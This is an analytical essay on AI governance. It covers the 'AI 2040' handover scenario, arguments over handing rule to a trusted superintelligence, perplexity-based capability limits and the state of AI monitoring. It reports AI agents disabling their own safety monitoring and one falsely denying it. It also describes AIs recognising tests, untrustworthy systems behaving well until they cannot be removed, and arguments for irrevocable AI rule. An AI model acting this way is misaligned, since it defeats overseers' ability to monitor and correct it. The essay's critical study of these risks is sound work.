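The dividend solves the problem of lost wages as long as the government keeps paying it. It also gives voters a stake in the hardware, because the payment rises and falls with computing power. A president who carried out the threat to destroy the hardware would cancel nearly every household's income.

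People may lose privacy too. Inspectors need to see what AI systems are doing, and by the mid-2030s people use AI for business plans, medical advice and political campaigns. The plan would allow computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, for services that keep no record of what customers ask, 100 million for services that keep some records, and 100 billion for services with no such protection. Only about a millionth of the computing power would be fully private. One of the plan's authors replied that privacy would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A could work with a much larger private share. If so, governments should write the larger share into the treaty, because people who want to oppose the government in 2036 will need AI that the government can't monitor.

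### What AI takes over in 2040

In the story, alignment has become a science by 2038. Companies have a standard procedure for making an AI honest and can write goals directly into it instead of hoping that training produces them. People begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over power to them in 2040.

Humans hand over only part of government to AIs. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes a "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons and the ability to stop a coup, from a policy layer. AIs get the final say over the sovereignty layer because by then the remaining dangers come mostly from people who might break the treaty or start a war. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. But if one of them orders a nuclear attack for no good reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses.

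This power goes to many AIs, none of them more capable than top human experts. Each country gives its own AIs the values it prefers, or leaves the choice to companies and citizens, and the AIs settle conflicts by bargaining in ways that people can't follow. AI 2040 has superintelligence arriving soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them wait. Either way, people would be relying on the AIs' judgement about when to build something far more powerful than anyone has controlled before.

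The governments in the Consortium make the decision to hand over, on the advice of regulators and researchers. Until then, countries other than the United States and China have been more or less observers. A critic who was a paid consultant to the project pointed out that a coordinated handover seems to leave little room for each country's citizens to decide how much influence AI should have there. He also thought two years was far too short for ordinary people to understand the change and consent to it.

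The plan then depends on evidence that the AIs deserve trust. In the best case, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind and prove that the new ones are aligned, or at least that they accept correction. Otherwise people would rely on experiments, lie detectors for AI, and years of good behaviour under supervision. A lie detector can't expose an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes it shares human goals. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak evidence of how an AI would act once it controlled the missiles.

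Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* on the project's own blog, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects that companies under pressure would get approval for weak arguments. The scenario gives researchers a decade and an enormous AI workforce to solve this problem, which may be enough. But AIs would do most of the research, and other AIs would do most of the checking. Rival companies and countries can check one another's results, but total transparency weakens this safeguard because companies that share their algorithms are more likely to miss the same problems.

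The division between the two layers would be hard to maintain, because whoever controls the use of force will sometimes have to settle political questions, even if they don't want to. Suppose a president postpones an election after a cyberattack on the voting system. The Supreme Court rules against her, Congress backs her, and half the country thinks she is staging a coup. An AI whose job is to stop coups would have to decide whether she is still the president. It could defer to the court, but then someone would have to decide what it should do if a president packs the court first.

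Astral Codex Ten describes no procedure for taking the sovereignty layer back. This fits the purpose of the handover, since a leader who could recover the missiles at will could also recover them to use them. If leaders could not take the layer back, the new system would be safer against reckless ones but also hard to correct.

### A hopeful story and its critics

The consultant's main complaint was that *AI 2040* mixes hopes with predictions, so readers can't tell which parts the authors want. The handover in 2040 might be the best outcome they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they think will persuade people. He feared that most people would learn only that well-known safety advocates recommend giving power to AI by 2040. He had advised the authors to remove every date after the treaty, since the right pace would depend on how research went and how people voted.

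Larsen replied that a supplement separates the scenario's aspirations from its expectations. A sympathetic reviewer added that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and that nobody can test a plan in detail without dates. The need for testing is a good reason to put dates in the text, but a weak one for putting 2040 in the title. The consultant is also right that the story hides alternatives. If the authors want a slower handover, readers need to know what prevents it, such as a technical obstacle, a treaty that might not last, or voters who want the benefits sooner.

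His second criticism seems to have had more effect. The scenario treats rivalry with China as the central problem, whereas he expected leaders in both countries to worry more about what AI would do to their power at home, and to slow down for that reason. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. By December, Lifland (2026) was recommending, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for Plan A or Plan S. Lifland still thinks international agreement is likely to be necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

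Other readers found the long plateau unbelievable. One argued that millions of AIs as able as the best human scientists could not work for years without producing superintelligence, whatever the rules were. An author asked who would build it, since research on licensed chips would be public and a secret project would have too few chips. The critic answered that "a million digital von Neumanns" would not stay within anyone's political order.

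The answer in "AI 2040" is strong against a rogue company or a hidden laboratory. It is weaker against the AIs, because it assumes that the monitoring works. OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026, and those agents were less capable than the ones in the scenario. The data centres of 2035 would have far better security, and companies would no longer be racing. But the safeguards would have to work every day for about five years against AIs that understood computer security as well as any human alive.

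A new kind of algorithm could also make superintelligence possible with little hardware. One supporter replied that people have long looked for such a breakthrough without finding it. That gives some reassurance that human researchers won't find one, but billions of expert AIs might, unless governments can actually stop them from working on the problem.

The authors have also written accounts of how the treaty might fail. In these, alarms go off and the officials responsible explain them away, or a leader decides to move ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him. A threat of destruction can deter a government that knows it is cheating, but it is much less effective against one that has convinced itself it isn't.

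### Who could still say no?

Before 2040, governments would have more control over AI than in any arrangement considered so far. They would set the ceiling and be able to see the research, and the two strongest, the United States and China, could each halt most of the other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists that last power among the rules for data centres. But control would be very unequal, and a voter in Kenya or Brazil would have almost no say.

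People's ability to use this control would decline during the 2030s. In 2031 a president can still understand what continual learning is and why her regulators fear it. By 2037 AIs do most of the research, people see mainly what other AIs choose to report, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs that might help them keep any relevant skills. People would at least be rich enough to survive a shutdown. In AI 2040's model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, so a country that lost 99 per cent of its output could still be twice as rich as at the start, provided that its farms and power stations kept running and people still knew how to run them. A government that wanted to keep a shutdown possible would need the kind of manual reserve discussed earlier.

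After 2040, people could still choose their taxes, schools and leaders, possibly for centuries. But they could not enforce a decision that the AIs regarded as a threat to peace, and they could regain control of the weapons only if the AIs agreed. People would therefore not have effective control, even if the AIs never abused their position.

A smaller handover would achieve much of what AI 2040 aims for. Governments could require two keys for a nuclear launch, one held by a person and one by an AI, so that neither could start a nuclear war alone. The AI would have no command over soldiers or police, and people could replace it through a slow procedure, such as votes in several countries a year apart. The delay would stop a reckless president from quickly bypassing the AI, while still letting a lasting majority remove it. This arrangement would do less to prevent a coup, because an AI that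 can only withhold its key can't defend a parliament. It would also require far weaker evidence that the AI was trustworthy, since a faulty AI could block a launch but couldn't take over the country.

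## Handing decisions to a trusted superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, people let AIs make the final decisions about nuclear weapons and coups but still choose their own taxes and schools. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered much larger transfers of power in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two beliefs that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety disagrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first but think that putting aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible.

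### Government as a service

One argument for handover treats the state as a provider of services. On this view, people need the state because it keeps the peace, settles disputes, mends roads and pays pensions. They want working sewers, for example, but few want to help run them. If an AI could provide all of these services better, the case for automating the state would resemble the case for automating a tax office.

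Democracies already delegate like this on a small scale. British ministers set interest rates until 1997, when they gave the job to the Bank of England, partly because a minister facing an election is tempted to cut rates too soon. Most voters have never minded losing their indirect control over rates. But Parliament can repeal the law that gives the bank this power, and the Treasury can overrule the bank in extreme economic circumstances, so this is a precedent only for delegation that people can end.

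Supporters of handover only have to believe that AI would govern better than people do. Human rulers started two world wars, and around 1960 China's leaders caused a famine that killed tens of millions. An AI that made one serious mistake every decade might still be a great improvement on human government.

Mills reports that people who hold this view often compare AI to driverless cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. The analogy works for tasks where people agree on what counts as failure, as they do with car crashes. The passenger in a driverless car also still chooses the destination. Governing has no comparable record, because people who disagree about whether a country should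 be richer or more equal will also disagree about which government did better.

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists starting with the one closest to today's arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name refers to the Turkish army, which for decades saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. It let politicians govern but overthrew them when it thought they threatened the constitution, as in 1960 and 1980. An AI in that role would do much the same job as the one that stops coups in *AI 2040*. The Turkish precedent isn't encouraging, because the army judged for itself when the constitution was in danger, and elected governments took decades to bring it under control.

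The next two names suggest an AI chief executive and a legislature of benevolent AIs. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only prevents violence, theft and fraud. An AI watchman would therefore interfere with most people less than a president does, but it comes later in the list, perhaps because nobody could vote it out. Effective control depends much more on whether people can dismiss an AI than on how often it interferes.

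In the last version, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo quotes Alexander as preferring to "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and takes this to be the version Alexander favours. The attraction is that any list of instructions would contain the mistakes of the people who wrote it, and an AI wiser and kinder than those people would do better without one.

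### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career developing an objection to benevolent rule. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he illustrates it with Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law allows him to forbid nearly all of it. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than an absence of interference, and that Nora is unfree because she can do what she wants only as long as Torvald is willing to let her.

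In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit says that one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it has the power to interfere in that choice and the other does not control that power. This is true even if the first party never uses the power. Torvald's kindness makes interference less likely, but he can withdraw it, so Nora has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit says free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

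Robert Sparrow applied this to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024). He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people are lucky the machines might keep them as pets. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly try to ensure that it will stay sympathetic to human interests. Sparrow argues that success would not make people free. As long as the AI can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, it dominates them, and the pets of kind owners are still pets. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Elon Musk has a similar picture of the future and, Mills reports, recently repeated that people will become "like pet Labradors". (He also supports technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up.)

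Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit exaggerates. They argue that how much an unused power matters depends on how likely its holder is to use it, so if Torvald were certain never to interfere, Nora would have little to complain about. This objection is stronger for AI than for husbands, because engineers might be able to fix a machine's values in a way that nobody can fix Torvald's. It also makes the case for handover depend on how certain people can be that the AI won't interfere.

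Pettit does not object to every transfer of power, either. He imagines a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, making her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink tonight, she frustrates him but does not dominate him, because he can end the arrangement tomorrow. By the same reasoning, an AI could run every hospital in a country without dominating anyone, if people could take the hospitals back at a year's notice. The argument from freedom is therefore an objection to the "God" version, but it allows a great deal of delegation. It also depends heavily on who could make the friend return the key if she refused.

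### Who would make the AI keep its word?

A defender of handover can reply that citizens already live under powers they can't individually resist, such as the police. Thomas Simpson argued against Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that even in an ideal republic, the other citizens could always unite to oppress any one person. If that possibility is enough to make people unfree, an AI ruler would not take away any freedom they have now.

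Pettit answers that citizens can share control of a state that none of them controls alone. When a decision goes against someone, she should be able to see it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. The police, clerks and soldiers who make up the state can enforce this by refusing to serve a government that stops answering to anyone. Although shared control is often weak and minorities have good reason to doubt that it protects them, it relies on human beings who could change sides.

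In 1660, after a ruinous war with Sweden, an assembly of Danish nobles, clergy and townsmen made the crown hereditary and allowed Frederick III to take absolute power. A law of 1665 forbade his successors to give any of it away. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, when crowds marched on the palace in Copenhagen and Frederick VII agreed to give it up. The Danes could recover power because their kings still needed officials, taxpayers and soldiers, and because no king could guarantee what the next one would want. An AI that ran its own army and never died would not need people's support or have a successor who might want something different.

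Another reply is that welfare matters more than a share in government. Almost nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who cannot vote and will probably never become citizens, yet millions have moved there for the wages. This is good evidence that many people will trade political influence for a better life. But most of these migrants can go home if conditions get worse, whereas nobody could leave after a worldwide handover. Migrants whose employers have kept their passports have often fared badly.

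Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want control. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He argued that governments facing elections and a free press have to respond when famine threatens. On this view, votes are valuable because they protect people's welfare, whether or not anyone enjoys voting. An AI that cared about people would not need this pressure to look after them. But if it stopped caring, nobody could pressure it, and nothing would protect people's welfare.

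Perhaps the AI could be obliged to respect people's choices, for example by obeying referendums or stepping down if a large majority asked. Someone would have to enforce this obligation. If the AI enforces it on itself, people are again relying on its character, though the technical means of making values permanent might make that character very durable. If other AIs enforce it, they have to be willing to act against another AI, which the agents of July 2026 mostly were not. If people enforce it, they need a veto that works without the AI's help, which means they have kept the final say and have not carried out the fifth version of handover.

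The obligation could also become worthless even if everyone acted in good faith. Once people could no longer do the AI's work themselves, they would always vote to keep the AI, even when they disliked what it was doing. An AI that meant to respect their choices would therefore have to devote resources to keeping people able to manage without it.

### How much proof is enough?

For the last version, Alexander requires that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo finds it unclear how they ever could. The AI's past behaviour is the obvious evidence, but what it can prove is limited.

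Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers start out 90 per cent confident that an AI deserves trust. They think there is an 8 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy and careless, and a 2 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy and patient, so that it will behave perfectly until nobody can remove it. Each year of supervised work would expose half of the careless systems. After one year without any misconduct, the probability that the AI deserves trust is

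0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04 + 0.02) = 93.8 per cent

The probability that the AI is trustworthy is 97.8 per cent after ten years and the same after a thousand, because a patient but untrustworthy system has the same record as a trustworthy one. A method of reading the AI's intentions that exposed half of the patient systems would raise the probability to 98.9 per cent for an AI that passed. Such methods exist only in early forms, and a superintelligent system might know how they work.

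Whether 97.8 per cent is enough depends on the alternative. Give a permanent handover to a trustworthy AI a value of 100, and a permanent handover to an untrustworthy one a value of 0. People could instead let the AI do the same work but keep the ability to dismiss it. Call the value of that *a* if the AI is trustworthy and *b* if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the AI deserves trust, a permanent handover is better only when

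*p* > *b* / (*b* + 100 − *a*)

| Value of dismissible AI if it is trustworthy (*a*) | Value if it is not (*b*) | Confidence needed for a permanent handover |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 71% |
| 95 | 50 | 91% |
| 99 | 50 | 98% |
| 95 | 10 | 67% |

In the example, the third row requires slightly more confidence than any amount of good behaviour could provide. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on two questions about the alternative rather than on how kind the AI would be.

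One is how much people lose by keeping the power to dismiss it. For most of the benefits, they seem to lose very little, because an AI doesn't have to rule anyone to cure cancer or design a better power station. But a permanent handover has an advantage where human leaders are the danger, because a president who can dismiss the AI can do so in order to start a war. Someone who expects such wars will put *a* well below 100.

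The other question is whether people's power to dismiss the superintelligence would work when they needed it. If they have forgotten how to run anything, *b* might be 10 instead of 50, and the last row shows that much weaker evidence would then justify a permanent handover. Uncomfortably, the more dependent people become, the more reasonable it looks to give up their remaining control. This is better seen as a reason to keep *b* high while that is still easy.

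The numbers are also based on the assumption that an AI that is trustworthy at the handover will always remain so, but even Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out every source of drift in an AI's values.

### Who may decide for everyone?

Even perfect proof that a superintelligence was benevolent would not settle who has the right to put it in charge. Teslo finds it hard to see what role the consent of most of humanity would play, or what democracy would mean afterwards. A company that switched on such a ruler would be deciding how eight billion people are governed after asking almost none of them.

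A vote would be better, but an irrevocable decision is an odd thing to vote on. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because others respect his choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end it. A society that voted for permanent rule by AI would give up its freedom in the same way and bind its children too. Supporters can fairly answer that refusing also binds the children, who will inherit whatever wars and accidents human government produces without having voted on it. But those children could still choose a handover later, whereas they couldn't reverse a permanent one.

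*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast AI should advance, but such an assembly could also consider whether to hand decisions to a superintelligence. A thousand members drawn by lot from the whole world would include about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans, a very different distribution from that of influence over AI today. The assembly would still need somebody to carry out its decisions, and its members would probably learn about the subject from AI companies or from AI itself.

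Most Americans appear to oppose handing major decisions to AI. Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to be representative of US adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. The questions were about AI that works as intended, so the respondents were not simply afraid that it would kill them.

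Only 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent agents to exist, so at least 14 per cent of the sample rejected rule by such agents but didn't ask for a world without them. This is roughly the view of someone who wants superintelligent agents to serve people.

The poll covers only one country, and opinions about a world that nobody has seen may change when people see it. People also tend to prefer whatever they are used to. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it for reality. Nearly half said they would stay, although most people say they would never enter such a simulation. People who had grown up under a benevolent AI might be just as unwilling to give it up. A handover could therefore become popular after the fact, but its popularity wouldn't show that earlier generations had been wrong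 to refuse it, and would tell us little about whether the people who imposed it had any right to.

### What people inside the companies believe

By autumn 2026, people were arguing publicly about who wanted to hand decisions to a trusted superintelligence. Teslo published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies held some version of handoverism, and that the share was higher among people in core roles inside them.

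Parekh says she spent those weeks talking to people in and around the companies, and her estimate seems to rest on her impression of these conversations. Even a random sample of 50 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the people a newcomer happens to meet are not a random sample. "Some version" also includes people who are merely resigned to AI rule as a way of avoiding something worse. Critics have since repeated the figure as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim. Her estimate is decent evidence that the view is common among these people, though the figure itself is unreliable.

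Dean Ball of OpenAI focused on people's resignation to AI rule in his Harvard lecture, which he published as *The Silent Consensus* on 18 November. He said that the people who share this consensus agree that AI rule is inevitable, but not that it would be good. Ball wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and the Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. This is a large concession, because such competition is the main reason others give for expecting people to lose control. Ball notes that the essay's views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

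A colleague of his who posts as roon was less hopeful. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but for decades the organisations that succeeded have been those that gave more of themselves to the coming machine world.

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also described an old company slide, which had come to light in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

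Her sources are anonymous. The executives she quotes on the other side work at Meta and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Mowshowitz thinks the view her article attributes to "top AI executives" is largely a line that OpenAI likes to promote. He also doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval or reflected Amodei's own words.

Amodei's earlier public remarks are firmer evidence, but they are mixed. He told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

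He answered Mills within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A Chinese account of the same post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), adds his reason, which is that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This is close to Pettit's view, since the objection is to the kind of rule, however well the ruler behaves.

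Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases, though he accepts that society may need to slow some uses. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

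The distinction between tasks and government makes sense for clear cases, such as driving a taxi (a task) and commanding the army (government), but it is hard to apply to cases in between. Deciding who gets what income, which Amodei had once imagined AI doing, looks much more like government, and so does allocating hospital places for a whole country. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his post did not address his earlier remarks. An AI could also end up governing through tasks alone, if it did enough of them and nobody could check the results.

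Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejected Ball's label. Mowshowitz reports that he denied and disavowed the supposed silent consensus. His denial is some evidence against it, because he is the sort of person Ball and Teslo had in mind, though one researcher can't speak for all his colleagues.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh gives the example of Tom Brown, a co-founder, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's plans, reviewed Amodei's record and found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

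The evidence favours Mowshowitz on what Amodei has said he wants. Amodei has never publicly called for AI to govern, and an explicit denial is stronger evidence than an inference from an essay about possible futures. Williams has a stronger case about the company, since Brown's remark and the accounts of Mills's sources support the same conclusion. But expecting a handoff is different from wanting one, and "handoverism" has come to mean both.

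The systems that companies build may matter more than their leaders' beliefs. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September, and its rivals are automating their research too. A company could sincerely oppose a handover and still help to create a world in which refusing one would be too damaging. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who wants people to stay in control, thinks trustworthy AI systems could help by monitoring other systems and staying ahead of them. He also expects people to lose control quickly on the present path, and he doesn't know a good way to cap the rate of progress. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

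## Limiting how far AI may surpass people

People who feel unable to stop on their own might accept a rule that stopped everyone at once. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. The limits would apply even to well-behaved systems, because Altman and Brockman doubt that alignment alone would keep people in control.

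The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman don't suggest a level for the first limit, anyone to check that companies obey it, or a penalty for those that don't. They think society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the rule about safeguards, since a company that couldn't meet it would have to stop. But it is fair about limits that rise with human ability, because that ability might include what people can do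 with AI's help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people assisted by one generation of trusted AI can supervise a generation 1.5 times as capable. Once they trust the new generation, they use it to supervise the next. After ten rounds, the limit on AI capability is 58 times as high, although people's unaided ability has not changed. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of producing AI that deserves the trust, the chance that all ten rounds succeed is only 60 per cent.

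### Perplexity

To enforce a limit, someone has to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text.

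A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the *N* tokens that actually appear in a text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores are better. Take a text of four tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01)/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.2. On average the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity is 0.58 and its perplexity 1.8.

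overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores that Pachocki disclosed. The last column below converts each one into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
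| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The first ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, differs from a model that makes mathematical discoveries by only ten percentage points, but small differences add up over a long text. The stronger model would assign a typical 1,000-token passage about 10^100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

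A regulator would therefore have to set a precise limit without knowing what a model at that level could do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. It is also unclear what "relative to people" would mean on this scale. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small early language models, so by perplexity alone, AI surpassed people years ago.

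### Does predicting text make AI hard to control?

There is good reason to expect some connection. A model that can predict the next line of a proof has probably learned something about why proofs work, and one that can predict the next step of a cyberattack knows something about cyberattacks. OpenAI's scores also improved steeply in 2026, when its models' abilities were advancing rapidly.

The years before that fit much less well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time its models learned to reason at length and work as agents, mostly through training that came after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly due to how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz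 doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

Whether AI can escape control also depends on many things besides the model. The 1,200 agents that found one another in July 2026 were dangerous partly because there were so many of them and they could communicate. Perplexity doesn't reflect the number of agents, since a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one.

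Companies could also cheat easily. They normally compete for the best score, but under a limit they might deliberately seek a worse one. One method is to change how the model divides text into tokens. If the text in the example had been divided into eight shorter tokens rather than four, the first model could still give the whole text a probability of 0.01, but its log-perplexity would fall from 1.15 to 0.58. It would then appear as good as the second model without having improved. A company that wanted its model to look less capable could use longer tokens.

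Regulators could prevent that trick by scoring models per character instead of per token. It is harder to stop a company from submitting a deliberately weakened copy, or from excluding text like the test's from its training data. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, which other companies can't use. A shared test would need text that no company had seen, and inspectors who could confirm they were testing the real model.

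Perplexity is still useful for following one company's progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for setting limits, and a colleague prefers it to computing power because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. It would be a reasonably good warning sign but a poor sole basis for a legal limit.

### How well people can monitor AI now

OpenAI's first threshold depends on monitoring, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests that the most capable models may already have reached it.

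Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined this conclusion in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, it thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports OpenAI's case for limiting capability, but it also means that most of the protection could disappear as models become more capable.

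The same month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that monitoring has to withstand interference from the system it watches, even when that system has no plan to escape.

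Reading a model's internal activity might be better than watching its behaviour, because internal activity may be harder for the model to fake. Jack Lindsey, who works on this at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but his team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

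Altman and Brockman could make their first threshold much more precise, for example by requiring companies to plant violations and show that their monitors catch at least 99 in 100. If the monitors caught all of 300 planted violations, people could be 95 per cent confident that the true catch rate was at least 99 per cent, provided that real violations resembled the planted ones. That condition matters because, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Paul Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

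### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei would limit how fast AI improves but does not set a level at which it has to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the July attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, he saw little point in a slowdown because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

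*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would let governments block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It has also postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

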